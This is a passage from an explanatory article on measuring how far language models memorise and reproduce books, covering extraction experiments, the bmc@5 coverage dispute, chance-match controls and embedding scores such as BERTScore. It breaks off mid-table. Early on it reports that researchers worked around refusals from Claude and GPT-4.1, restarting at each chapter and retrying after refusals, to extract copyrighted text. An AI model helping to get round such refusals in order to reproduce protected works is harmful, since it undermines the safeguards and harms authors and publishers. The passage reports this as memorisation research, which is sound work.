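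The Stanford team tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model a short opening passage from a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, but the team had to work around refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The team supplied no other text from the book, so a match of several hundred words can't have been copied from the prompt.

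They went beyond the opening only if the model's first reply was a loose match for the book's next words, which they judged by the longest common run. No model got that far with *The Duchess War*, a romance novel. Nor did any model get that far with the negative control, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the models' training. The other twelve books gave these results:

| Near-verbatim recall, in % (<1 includes zero) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
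|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5 | 9.4 | 14.8 | not run |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 95.8 | 76.8 | 70.3 | 4.0 |
| *1984* | 95.5 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6 | <1 | <1 | <1 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | <1 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | <1 |
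| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6 | <1 | 1.3 | <1 |
| *Beloved* | 2.0 | <1 | <1 | <1 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | <1 | <1 | <1 | not run |
| *Catch-22* | <1 | <1 | <1 | not run |

The team's detailed word counts give slightly lower figures for the first *Harry Potter* book, including 92.3% for Claude, but the overall pattern is the same. Claude reproduced four books almost completely, including two still under copyright in the United States. All four models reproduced thousands of words of the first *Harry Potter* book.

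The table can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised, because each figure comes from one run and the team tuned the settings separately for each model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which keeps its recall low however much it may have memorised. When the team restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text from it.

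Low percentages can also hide long copies, because the denominator is a whole book. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words. The longest single block is a useful second figure. For the first *Harry Potter* book, it was 9,070 words from Gemini, 6,658 from Claude, 6,337 from Grok and 821 from GPT-4.1, and even the shortest of these is too long to be a coincidence.

Near-verbatim recall also doesn't show how much of the output is copied. When the team asked Claude to continue *The Hobbit*, which has about 95,000 words, it wrote 167,153 words, of which 66,891 matched the book. Recall was therefore 70%, but precision was only 40%. A publisher would look at recall to see how much of the book a determined user could obtain, but a reader would need precision to know how much of the output is Tolkien's.

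### What the procedure misses by design

Much of the unmatched text was still closely related to the books. In *A Game of Thrones*, "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood", and the figure is tall, gaunt and hard as old bones. When GPT-4.1 continued the book, it wrote "A shadow emerged from the trees, tall and gaunt", in armour as pale as bone. The longest run shared by the two versions is five words. A coverage measure with a five-word minimum would count it, but Cooper rejects that minimum as too short. In another passage, GPT-4.1 had the book's young knight, Ser Waymar, fight the same inhuman enemies and fall in the snow while his companion Will watched helplessly.

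Neither passage counted towards near-verbatim recall. This is correct for a measure of copied wording, but a lawyer or a novelist might well regard the second passage as reuse of the book's characters and events. The team noticed similar reuse of names, themes and plot in the output of all four models but didn't try to measure it.

The procedure also misses exact copies that come in a different order from the book. Step 1 searches for further matches only before or after the blocks it has already found, so the blocks always follow the same order in both texts. If a model outputs the second half of a book and then the first, only about half of the copied words can count. Repeated passages count once, and the repeats count as additional text, as with the long stretches repeated in Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby*. The team suggests running the procedure again on the unmatched text to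 find such passages.

Short quotations score zero, even an exact one of 99 words, which is more than twice the conventional minimum for extraction. This is acceptable when the question is how much of a novel a model can reproduce. For news articles, poems or song lyrics, a researcher would need a much lower minimum and should rerun the negative controls at the new length, because shorter matches arise by chance more often.

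The lighthouse paraphrase also scores zero, and would even as one sentence in a book-length paraphrase. A paraphrase contains few long matching runs for step 1 to find, and the later steps can only join or discard the runs that step 1 finds.

### Estimating near-verbatim copies from probabilities

Scoring an output shows what a model wrote on one occasion. With an open model, researchers can also calculate how likely it is to write a particular passage, without generating any text. They give the model the preceding words and multiply together the probabilities it assigns to each token in the passage. Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token passage as extractable if the result is at least 0.1%, or about one success in a thousand attempts, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token (a geometric mean). Llama 1 30B had a 35.2% probability of producing one quotation from *The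 Great Gatsby*, so a user who supplied the preceding words would need about three attempts on average.

The exact probability has the same weakness as an exact match, because a model that has memorised a passage may divide its probability among several versions of it. For another sequence from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B gave the exact wording a probability of 0.143 and two slightly different versions 0.148 and 0.067. These sum to 0.358, and there are many other close variants.

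*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* estimates the total probability of all versions within a chosen Levenshtein distance of the original, measured in tokens. The main experiments allow five edits in a 50-token passage. Calculating the full total is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two of the 50 tokens. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because a reliable estimate for a passage near the 0.1% threshold requires about 100,000 outputs.

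Beam search avoids most of this work by following only the most likely continuations. The program keeps 20 partial continuations and extends each one with the 40 most likely next tokens. It keeps the 20 most likely of the resulting 800 and repeats the process. After the fiftieth token, it has up to 800 complete continuations with their exact probabilities, and it adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. The total is a lower bound, because the program may have dropped some close versions. For the *Gatsby* sequence above, the total was 0.716, five times the probability of the exact wording. This took about as much computation as generating 20 outputs.

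The difference can be much larger. For some passages of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B had zero probability of generating the exact wording but a probability above 0.85 of generating a near-verbatim version. The exact probability can be zero because the calculation follows a common way of generating text in which the model chooses only among its 40 most likely next tokens. If the book's token is not among those 40 at any one of the 50 steps, the model cannot produce the exact passage. An odd space in the digital copy of the book could be enough to cause this. In one passage, the typical difference was a space after the dash in "money—that", and the near-verbatim probability was 0.777.

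Testing only for exact wording would have missed 1,606 overlapping passages of *The Great Gatsby* for Llama 2 70B. Their probabilities fell below the 0.1% threshold for exact wording but passed it when near-verbatim versions counted, and 1,289 of them had an exact probability of zero. For Llama 2 7B, the smallest model in the family, this test would have missed 76 passages.

The choice of test also changes estimates of how much a model has memorised overall. The simplest test checks whether the model's single most predictable continuation is exactly right. For 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the continuation was exactly right 0.61% of the time, and allowing five edits raised this to 1.62%. With a test based on probabilities, 1.42% of passages passed on exact wording and 2.57% when close versions counted. The rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages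 from after the model's training, so the extra matches are unlikely to be chance.

A passage can stay within the five-edit tolerance even if an added "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. This is a minor problem for evidence of memorisation, because the other 49 or so tokens still have to match. Access is a more serious restriction, because the calculation needs the model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens at every step, and the companies behind commercial chatbots rarely give users that much information. Researchers who study those models generally have to score finished outputs.

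## Chance matches, prompt leakage and the need for controls

If an output shares an unbroken run of 400 words with a novel, coincidence can't explain it. Shorter matches are harder to interpret, and a 2026 dispute shows how much can depend on them. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported that large language models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books, with single copied passages of more than 460 words. Plaintiffs hoped to cite the study when they contacted Cooper, who accepts the long passages as genuine extraction but considers the percentages invalid.

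### How bmc@5 works

Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books. They first fine-tuned each model, training it further on a small set of examples. Each example paired a summary of a passage with the passage itself, so the models learned to expand summaries into prose. For 30 of the test books, the examples came from other books by the same author. For the other 51, all the examples came from books by Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of the 51.

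The team then calculated a score for each book and model, which they call book memorisation coverage, or bmc@5:

1. Cut the book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words.
2. Have GPT-4o summarise each excerpt in half as many words, naming the characters and keeping the original order.
3. Give the fine-tuned model the summary and the author's name, ask for a passage as long as the excerpt, and collect 100 outputs.
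4. Find every run of five or more words that an output shares with any part of the book.
5. Remove from these runs any stretch of five or more words that also appears in the prompt, and keep what is left only if it is still at least five words long.
6. Mark the remaining words as covered in the book.

bmc@5 = covered words / all words in the book

The covered words can come from many outputs. Suppose one output contains "the old keeper climbed the stairs", another contains "saw a tower at dusk and lit a cigar", and a third contains "trimmed the lamp for the ships". Each shares five consecutive words with the lighthouse sentence, and together they cover all fifteen. The sentence's bmc@5 is 100%, although no output reproduced more than a third of it. Repeated phrases also raise the score, because a single match covers every place where the phrase occurs in the book.

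A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, which together contain about 100 times as much text as the book. GPT-4o had the highest score, 91.9% for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Scores averaged 35.24% after same-author fine-tuning and 48.54% after fine-tuning on Murakami.

### Coverage from short runs

Five words are far fewer than the roughly 37 words (50 tokens) that researchers conventionally require to claim extraction. Many five-word phrases are ordinary English, and the program's definition of a word weakens the five-word requirement further. According to Cooper, the program splits contractions in two, so "don't think it's" has five words and could count as a match.

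A high score can therefore come almost entirely from short fragments. GPT-4o's outputs covered 43% of *The Love Hypothesis*, a romance novel by Ali Hazelwood, but none shared more than 17 consecutive words with the excerpt its prompt was based on. Cooper counted 24 such results among the 243 combinations of book and model, with coverage of 20% to 51% and no run longer than 20 words. These run lengths come from comparing each output only with its own excerpt, so they could miss longer matches elsewhere in the book.

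A revised version of the paper by Liu and colleagues includes a chance floor, the average score between unrelated texts. They paired each of 30 books with three unrelated books. Average coverage was 0.90% between the paired books, and 11.10% between each book and outputs that the fine-tuned models had written from summaries of the unrelated books. Both figures are well below the main results of 35.24% and 48.54%, so chance phrases alone can't explain those results.

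Researchers need to measure chance matches because simple calculations can greatly underestimate them. The earlier estimate for randomly matching words, one shared five-word run between two 100,000-word books, amounts to 0.005% of each book. The measured floor of 0.90% is about 180 times as high because writers share so many phrases. The model outputs match even more, probably in part because they contain so much more text.

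Fine-tuning also seems to raise the floor. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36% with summaries of the right books in its prompts, less than the fine-tuned models' 11.10% on the wrong books. Liu and colleagues report each result as a multiple of the score before fine-tuning, which makes the increases look larger than they would against the floor. GPT-4o's 64.4% for *The Book Thief* is 15.3 times its earlier score but only 5.8 times the average floor.

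The average control score is also a poor threshold for individual books, because some books evidently produce more short matches than others. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 15.3% on Cheryl Strayed's memoir *Wild* and 3.5% on Annie Proulx's *Close Range*. The control scores had a standard deviation of 4.41 points, so two standard deviations above the mean is about 19.9%. GPT-4o scored 19.6% on Ian McEwan's *On Chesil Beach*, just below that level, so the score alone is weak evidence that the model memorised the novel.

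Cooper complained that the paper didn't report how long the matches were. The revised version does, and assigns each covered word to the longest run that contains it:

| Length of run | Share of covered words, Murakami fine-tuning | Share of covered words, same-author fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

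Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% of covered words in runs of 50 or more as evidence that the coverage doesn't come from short generic matches. The table supports Cooper's view more than theirs, because over three-quarters of the covered words are in runs of fewer than ten words. With average coverage of 48.54%, runs of 50 words or more cover roughly 2.7% of a book, and runs of 20 or more cover about 5.7%. A 37-word minimum would give a figure between the two.

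Some books differ greatly from the average. GPT-4o's runs of 50 words or more cover 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. A much stricter minimum length would still leave strong evidence that the model had memorised a large part of these three books, but almost none for *The Love Hypothesis*.

### Words that the summaries supplied

A chance floor doesn't account for prompt leakage. Cooper illustrates this with an invented passage of Tolkien fan fiction in which "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" one night. The prompt includes a summary that mentions Frodo, his companion Sam, and their decision to "go down to the marsh". If the model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", it matches eight words of the passage, but it could have produced them by rewording the summary.

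Step 5 of the calculation doesn't catch this because the longest run of words that the summary shares with the match, "down to the marsh", is one word too short to remove. If the rule also removed four-word runs, only "Frodo and Sam went" would remain, and the match would be too short to count. Liu and colleagues advise against a limit below five words because it would discard most outputs, which suggests that outputs and summaries often share short phrases.

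The models don't need to be especially capable to do this. Cooper has seen Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, produce similar effects in control experiments. Cooper also found that the released code for GPT-4o includes an instruction to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave out no detail, which encourages the model to stay close to the summary. The code for the other two models seems to lack this instruction, so their scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's.

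Liu and colleagues found that, on average, a summary contained 57% of the excerpt's names and 20% of all its meaningful words, including names. They then checked whether summaries that overlapped more with their excerpts led to longer copies, using the longest match for each of 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model. The correlations between match length and four measures of overlap ranged from −0.024 to 0.082, so even the largest accounts for less than 1% of the variation in match length.

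This is good evidence that leakage doesn't explain the long copies. It is much weaker evidence about bmc@5, because it uses only the longest match for each excerpt, and most bmc@5 coverage comes from short matches. A correlation also can't detect leakage that affects all excerpts about equally. If every summary supplied enough names and phrases for a few extra matches, coverage would rise for every excerpt without creating a correlation.

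The location of the long matches is better evidence of memorisation. Among GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 39.9% came from a part of the book that the prompt did not summarise, compared with 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. A summary can't supply the detailed wording of a passage it doesn't describe. A short summary also can't supply the about 400 consecutive words that DeepSeek reproduced from an essay in Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*.

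Agreement among the models is less helpful. Their scores for individual books correlated at 0.90 or higher, and they tended to cover the same words. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data, which is plausible, but all three models also worked from the same summaries, so leakage would make them cover the same words too.

### The missing control

The most informative test would run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained, keeping the fine-tuning, summaries, number of outputs and matching rules the same. Liu and colleagues' chance floor can't replace this test because their prompts summarised a different book from the one they scored, so the prompts could not leak the scored book's characters and events. Cooper considers the new-book test difficult but feasible. A weaker alternative is to test the same books on a model that never trained on them,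 but such a model would be hard to find for famous novels.

Scores on new books could settle much of the dispute. If new books scored about 11%, the summaries would add little to the chance matches, and memorisation would be the best explanation for most of the remaining coverage. If they scored about 40%, most of the average result would have causes other than memorisation. The new books would need to resemble the old ones in genre and style, since the floor seems to vary a lot between books.

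Liu and colleagues ran a control that varied the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the models on short stories written by a language model and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. GPT-4o's coverage was 19.4%, compared with 72.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels gave results similar to Murakami's. They conclude that practice at expanding summaries isn't enough to produce high coverage, and that fine-tuning on real books brings back text a model memorised earlier.

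Cooper objects that this experiment doesn't vary the relevant factor, because *The Handmaid's Tale* was probably in the training data in every case. Fine-tuning on novels might also make a model better at turning a summary into the kind of wording novelists use, whether or not it has memorised the text. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories raised GPT-4o's coverage from 6.3% to 19.4%, while the longest run in any single output stayed at 18 words. Either the model recalled many more fragments but not longer passages, or the score rose for reasons other than memorisation.

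After fine-tuning on synthetic stories, the other two models still had long matches. Gemini had 28.2% coverage and a longest run of 64 words, and DeepSeek had 20.3% coverage and a longest run of 90. Runs this long are convincing evidence of extraction, so this control evidently doesn't remove all memorisation and can't serve as a baseline for chance matches.

Another result supports Liu and colleagues' case. Books with more Goodreads ratings tended to have higher coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.704. Memorisation would explain this well, since popular books appear more often in training data, whereas leakage has no obvious connection with popularity. However, popular fiction might also contain more stock phrases, so the correlation doesn't show how much of any one score is due to memorisation.

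There is strong evidence that the models memorised long parts of some books. But a bmc@5 of 48% doesn't show that a model memorised 48% of a book, and without the missing test nobody can say how large the correction should be.

### How much people repeat themselves

People also reuse their own phrases, which causes innocent matches that controls based on unrelated authors miss. A novelist's new book may share many short runs of words with earlier ones, so a model that imitates the novelist might produce the same phrases without having seen the new book. A suitable control compares two texts by the same person.

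Gupta and Ishihara (2026) included a control for how much people naturally repeat themselves in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, a study of Amazon product reviews. They chose 100 reviewers with consistent writing styles and took six reviews by each, on different kinds of product. They gave models three of a person's reviews and asked for a new one about something else in the same style. As the control, they compared each person's first three reviews with the other three.

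For each pair of texts, the study counted exact sentence matches and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the sentences' 3-grams. It then took each person's highest similarity and averaged these values. The simple prompt gave minimal instructions, and the complex one added guidance on style and told the model not to copy.

| Writer | Exact sentence matches, simple / complex prompt | Average highest similarity, simple / complex prompt |
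|---|---|---|
| The same person | 58 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 743 / 690 | 0.917 / 0.902 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 34 / 47 | 0.288 / 0.280 |
| Claude Opus | 11 / 17 | 0.226 / 0.269 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 38 / 2 | 0.218 / 0.089 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 13 / 1 | 0.294 / 0.095 |
| GPT 5.2 | 2 / 3 | 0.146 / 0.159 |

DeepSeek's 47 exact matches are weak evidence of copying, because people's own reviews had 58 exact matches with each other. Gemini's totals are about twelve times the human one, which is much stronger evidence that it copied from the prompt. A separate test of writing style attributed 32.5% of Gemini's reviews to the person it was imitating, compared with at most 2.5% for any other model, but much of that advantage probably came from reused sentences.

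The human figure isn't a universal threshold. Gupta and Ishihara selected people whose reviews were unusually consistent, so a typical reviewer may repeat less. Reviews may also contain more stock phrases than many other kinds of writing. Researchers studying novels would need their own figure, which they could get by comparing two novels by the same author.

For bmc@5, this control would be most useful after same-author fine-tuning, when a model has just learned the author's favourite phrases. Fine-tuning on Murakami doesn't teach the models the test author's phrases, though they may have learned them in their original training.

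### How the minimum length changes a result

A stricter definition of a match can reverse a conclusion, as happened in a study of how often models reproduce training text without any attempt at extraction. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, used three models with public training data, so they could search all of it for matches with each output. They compared ordinary prompts with extraction attempts, in which the model had to continue the first 50 tokens of a training document. Their propensity score is

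propensity = p / (p + c)

Here p is the rate of reproduction under ordinary prompts and c is the rate under extraction attempts. A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal.

With everyday English sentences as prompts, the model DFM Decoder scored 0.606. Taken literally, this means it reproduced training text about one and a half times as often under ordinary prompts as under attempts to extract it. But the measure counted any output that appeared in full somewhere in the training data, including outputs as short as "Thank you!". When Barmina and colleagues counted only full matches of at least 50 tokens, the score fell to 0.

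The 50-token minimum doesn't always lower the score. When OLMo 3 32B received no prompt, 41.4% of its outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the training data, more than four times the rate under extraction attempts. Its propensity score was 0.821 by this measure, compared with 0.744 by one based on near-verbatim recall. Most of the text was not sensitive, since 72 of the 100 outputs inspected were coding exercises or other code.

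The prompts used by Barmina and colleagues also served as a simple control for short matches. After they removed every sentence that appeared in full in the training data, the remaining sentences still shared runs averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens with it, or about five or six words. This is close to the minimum for bmc@5, but the comparison isn't exact, because they searched billions or trillions of tokens and chance matches with a single book would be shorter. The longest match in a prompt was 49 tokens, just below their own minimum match length. They acknowledge that they didn't calibrate this minimum on comparable text from outside the training data.

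### When reuse is rare

Most flags can be wrong even with a good control if reuse is rare. Barmina and colleagues found matching runs of at least 50 tokens in only 0.4–0.9% of outputs when the prompts were everyday sentences, and reuse of any particular publisher's text would be even rarer.

Suppose that a company checks 100,000 outputs, of which one in 1,000 reuses a protected text. Its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 90 of the 100 cases of reuse, along with 999 of the 99,900 innocent outputs. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, or about 8%. In general,

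precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of outputs that reuse a source, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. With π and r unchanged, a lower false-positive rate makes a large difference:

| False-positive rate | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 90 | 90% |

This is a good reason to accept lower recall in return for fewer false positives. If a long minimum match length halved recall to 45% but reduced the false-positive rate to 0.01%, the company would have 45 correct flags and about ten wrong ones, for a precision of 82%. It would miss more reuse, but a person could check every flag.

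It takes many controls to show that a false-positive rate is this low. If a detector flags none of N independent controls, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 controls and no flags, the rate could therefore be 0.3%, which in the example would mean about 300 wrong flags and a precision of 23%. To rule out a rate above 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 controls with no flags.

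A detector with poor precision can still give a useful estimate of how common reuse is overall. If F is the share of outputs that the detector flags, then

π = (F − f) / (r − f)

In the example, F is 1.089%, and the formula correctly gives 0.1%. But the estimate depends heavily on f. If the company thought the false-positive rate was 1.1% instead of 1%, the same data would give a negative rate of reuse. Cooper allows that many short matches could together support a claim about how much of a book a model has memorised, but only if a negative control supplies this kind of correction.

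## BERTScore and sentence embeddings: comparing meaning

The scores so far compare wording, so they can't detect the lighthouse paraphrase. Embeddings make it possible to compare meaning, because words like "ships" and "vessels" tend to have similar embeddings despite their different spellings. But two writers can independently produce texts with similar meanings, and an embedding score often can't distinguish that from reuse.

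### How BERTScore works

In *BERTScore* (2019), Zhang, Kishore and colleagues presented a score for grading translations and image captions that compares the embeddings of individual tokens. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the source through a language model such as Google's BERT and collect an embedding for each token, then do the same with the output. These embeddings are contextual, which means that they depend on the surrounding words. "Light" gets one embedding in "switched on the light" and another in "a light meal".
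2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every source token and every output token.
3. For each source token, keep the highest of its similarities. The average of these is the recall.
4. For each output token, keep its highest similarity to any source token. The average of these is the precision.
5. Combine precision and recall into F1.

In symbols, with m source tokens that have embeddings xᵢ and n output tokens that have embeddings yⱼ:

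R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

If the similarity were 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, R would be almost the same as ROUGE-1 recall. The difference is that BERTScore doesn't clip matches, so any number of tokens can match the same token in the other text.

BERTScore can optionally give rare words more weight. Each token's weight is its inverse document frequency, −log(share of reference sentences that contain it). If "the" appears in 600 of 1,000 reference sentences and "lamp" in two, their weights are about 0.5 and 6.2. This suits copy detection, where a shared rare word is better evidence than a shared "the", but the weights need to come from a large collection of texts. If the only reference is one suspected source, every word in it has a share of 1 and therefore a weight of −log(1) = 0, which leaves the weighted recall undefined.

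In practice, raw BERTScores cover only a narrow part of the scale, and unrelated sentences score well above zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a baseline b for each language and model by averaging the scores of a million pairs of random sentences from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. They then rescale:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

Rescaling with a baseline of 0.80 turns a raw score of 0.90 into 0.50. This makes scores easier to read but doesn't change their order, so it can't improve detection. It also corrects only for the scores that unrelated sentences get. Two articles about the same storm will usually score above the baseline even if their authors never read each other's work.

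BERTScore has as many settings as BLEU and ROUGE. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve language models and, for each one, used the layer whose embeddings worked best on translation data. Precision and recall can also differ sharply. In the image-captioning test, recall had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings, compared with −0.11 for precision. A paper that uses BERTScore as evidence of copying should report the model and layer, whether the score is precision, recall or F1, and whether it includes weighting or rescaling.

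### What the lighthouse sentences gain

ROUGE credits the paraphrase only for "at", "and" and "the". BERTScore also finds near matches for most of its other words, such as "vessels" for "ships", without a synonym dictionary. "Tower" has no direct equivalent in the paraphrase, but BERTScore gives it the similarity of its closest token, perhaps "lighthouse", instead of zero.

BERTScore also raises the score of the unrelated sentence. That sentence keeps its eight exact matches, and "sailor", "harbour" and "nets" are fairly close in meaning to "keeper", "tower" and "ships". "Dawn" and "dusk" are opposites, but language models often give them similar embeddings because writers use them in the same kinds of sentence. Only a calculation with a particular model could show whether the paraphrase scores higher.

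Zhang and colleagues use a clearer case to explain their approach. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", which has the right meaning. A comparison of meanings should separate these two easily because the wrong sentence is about travel. Separating candidates is much harder when both are about cars.

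Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that the cosine between BERT embeddings understates the similarity of frequent words, compared with human judgements. A paraphrase in common words may therefore score lower than an equally close one in rarer words.

### One embedding for a whole text

A sentence embedder produces a single embedding for a whole text, often by averaging the embeddings of its tokens. The score for two texts is the cosine between their embeddings. Developers usually train the embedder on pairs of sentences with similar and different meanings, so that the similar pairs get high scores.

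Comparing sentence embeddings takes much less compute than BERTScore when there are many texts, which is why large search systems use it. However, it gives only one score for each pair, without separate precision and recall, and doesn't identify which passages match. With BERTScore, a researcher who finds a high score can check which tokens matched.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested for memorisation in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* by giving models the first 40% of online comments and other short texts and comparing the continuations with the real endings, using ROUGE-L, BERTScore and embedding cosine. An embedding score needs a control here even more than ROUGE-L does. The opening reveals the topic, so a model that had never seen the text could write an ending on that topic and score well.

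### Shared topic counts more than shared information

In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (2020), Daniel Deutsch and Dan Roth measured how much of a metric's score comes from shared information rather than shared topic. They used news summaries in which experts had marked every phrase that expressed the same information as a phrase in a human-written summary, and calculated how much of each score came from matches between phrases with the same mark. This share averaged 25% for ROUGE-1 and 15% for BERTScore.

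BERTScore probably does worse partly because it matches every token to one in the other summary. A word with no equivalent there adds nothing to ROUGE, but BERTScore still counts its highest cosine similarity, which may be substantial. The comparison also slightly favours ROUGE because, when a repeated word could be paired in several ways, Deutsch and Roth chose the pairing with the most same-information matches.

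They also sorted the matches by grammar. Matches between nouns, names, verbs and other keywords, which show what a summary is about, made up 57.9% of BERTScore on the 2008 summaries. Matches in which a verb lined up along with its subject or object, which show who did what, made up 0.9%. The 0.9% understates how much BERTScore compares facts, since a phrase like "the Turkish journalist" conveys a fact without a verb. The 15% is better evidence because it is based on what experts marked.

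A topic score can do well at grading summaries. Deutsch and Roth found that a score based only on noun phrases predicted human ratings of summaries nearly as well as ROUGE. A grader mostly needs to tell good summaries from bad ones, and bad ones often leave out the main subjects. A topic score is less useful for copy detection, because the independently written texts that matter most are about the same subjects as the source. Two reporters who cover the same trial will name the same judge, defendant and charges, and their articles will have a high BERTScore even if their accounts disagree.

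### A test on medical questions

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a study of medical exams, gives figures for this effect. It tested whether language models had memorised the questions in public benchmarks by showing twelve models only the four answer choices and asking them to reconstruct the hidden question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each reconstruction meant the same as the original.

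Nananukul and Kejriwal then scored about 30,900 attempts against the originals in two ways. One was word overlap, with rare words weighted more heavily, and the other was the cosine between embeddings from MiniLM, a small sentence embedder. To measure chance, they scored each attempt against a random other question from the same benchmark. They made the same comparisons for short answers that the models had written without seeing the choices:

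| Average score | Random other item | Judge rejected | Judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed questions, cosine | 0.209 | 0.431 | 0.571 |
| Reconstructed questions, word overlap | 5.6% | 10.9% | 18.5% |
| Short answers, cosine | 0.100 | 0.284 | 0.695 |

Rejected reconstructions had a cosine of 0.431, about twice the chance level. Prompt leakage probably explains this, because the answer choices named diseases or drugs and so gave away the topic. Rejected attempts scored 0.222 above chance and accepted ones 0.362, so attempts that asked the wrong question still had about 60% of the accepted attempts' advantage over chance.

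The study uses AUC, the area under the curve, to measure how well each score separates accepted attempts from rejected ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three accepted attempts score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and two rejected ones score 0.5 and 0.3. The accepted attempt scores higher in five of the six possible accepted-rejected pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

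| AUC for reconstructed questions | Word overlap | MiniLM cosine |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| MedMCQA | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| MedBullets | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The embedding score did slightly better on all three benchmarks. On MedBullets, a rejected attempt still scored higher than an accepted one about a third of the time. AUC doesn't depend on how common reuse is, so a score with a high AUC can still have poor precision when reuse is rare.

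These figures measure agreement with the judge about content, not success at detecting copies. Two other raters, both Claude Opus 5.5, examined 120 of the accepted reconstructions. They agreed that 107 could have been inferred from the answer choices and textbook knowledge, so a score that agreed perfectly with the judge would mostly have identified good guesses. Neither rater found a reconstruction that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.

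### Negations and changed facts

Small changes in wording can reverse the meaning of a sentence without affecting its embedding much. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example based on a 44-word sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. When one of the two sentences was negated instead, the cosine rose to 0.98. This is only one pair, but *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that the short sentences "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" also have a high cosine.

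*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a sentence with a close paraphrase and with a negated version. People had rated the paraphrase 0.96 for similarity to the original, but most of the embedding models tested did not score it much higher than the negation.

Swapped roles are also hard to detect. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but ask for different things. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on pairs of Quora questions, some rearranged in this way. On ordinary pairs, BERTScore F1 separated paraphrases from non-paraphrases with an AUC of 0.761, compared with 0.740 for ROUGE-L. On the rearranged pairs, BERTScore fell to 0.685 and ROUGE-L to 0.536, barely better than chance. A classifier trained on both kinds of pair reached 0.831, so the embeddings evidently contain more information about roles than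 BERTScore uses.

Whether low sensitivity to negation is a fault depends on the purpose. If a model copies a paragraph and inserts "not" into one sentence, a high score is correct because the paragraph is still reused. But two independently written essays on opposite sides of a question may score almost as high as two that agree, and neither pair involves copying. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* describes a partial remedy, fine-tuning the embedder on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. This should help judge whether two texts make the same claim, but it could also lower the score of a copied passage with one word changed, so it isn't clearly an improvement for copy detection.

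### How high unrelated text can score

Embedding scores can be high even when an output has no connection with its reference at all. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, studied systems that try to reconstruct the speech a person is hearing from magnetic recordings of the brain. As a check, they scored fixed phrases that didn't depend on the recordings:

| Fixed output | BERTScore F1 | Word error rate |
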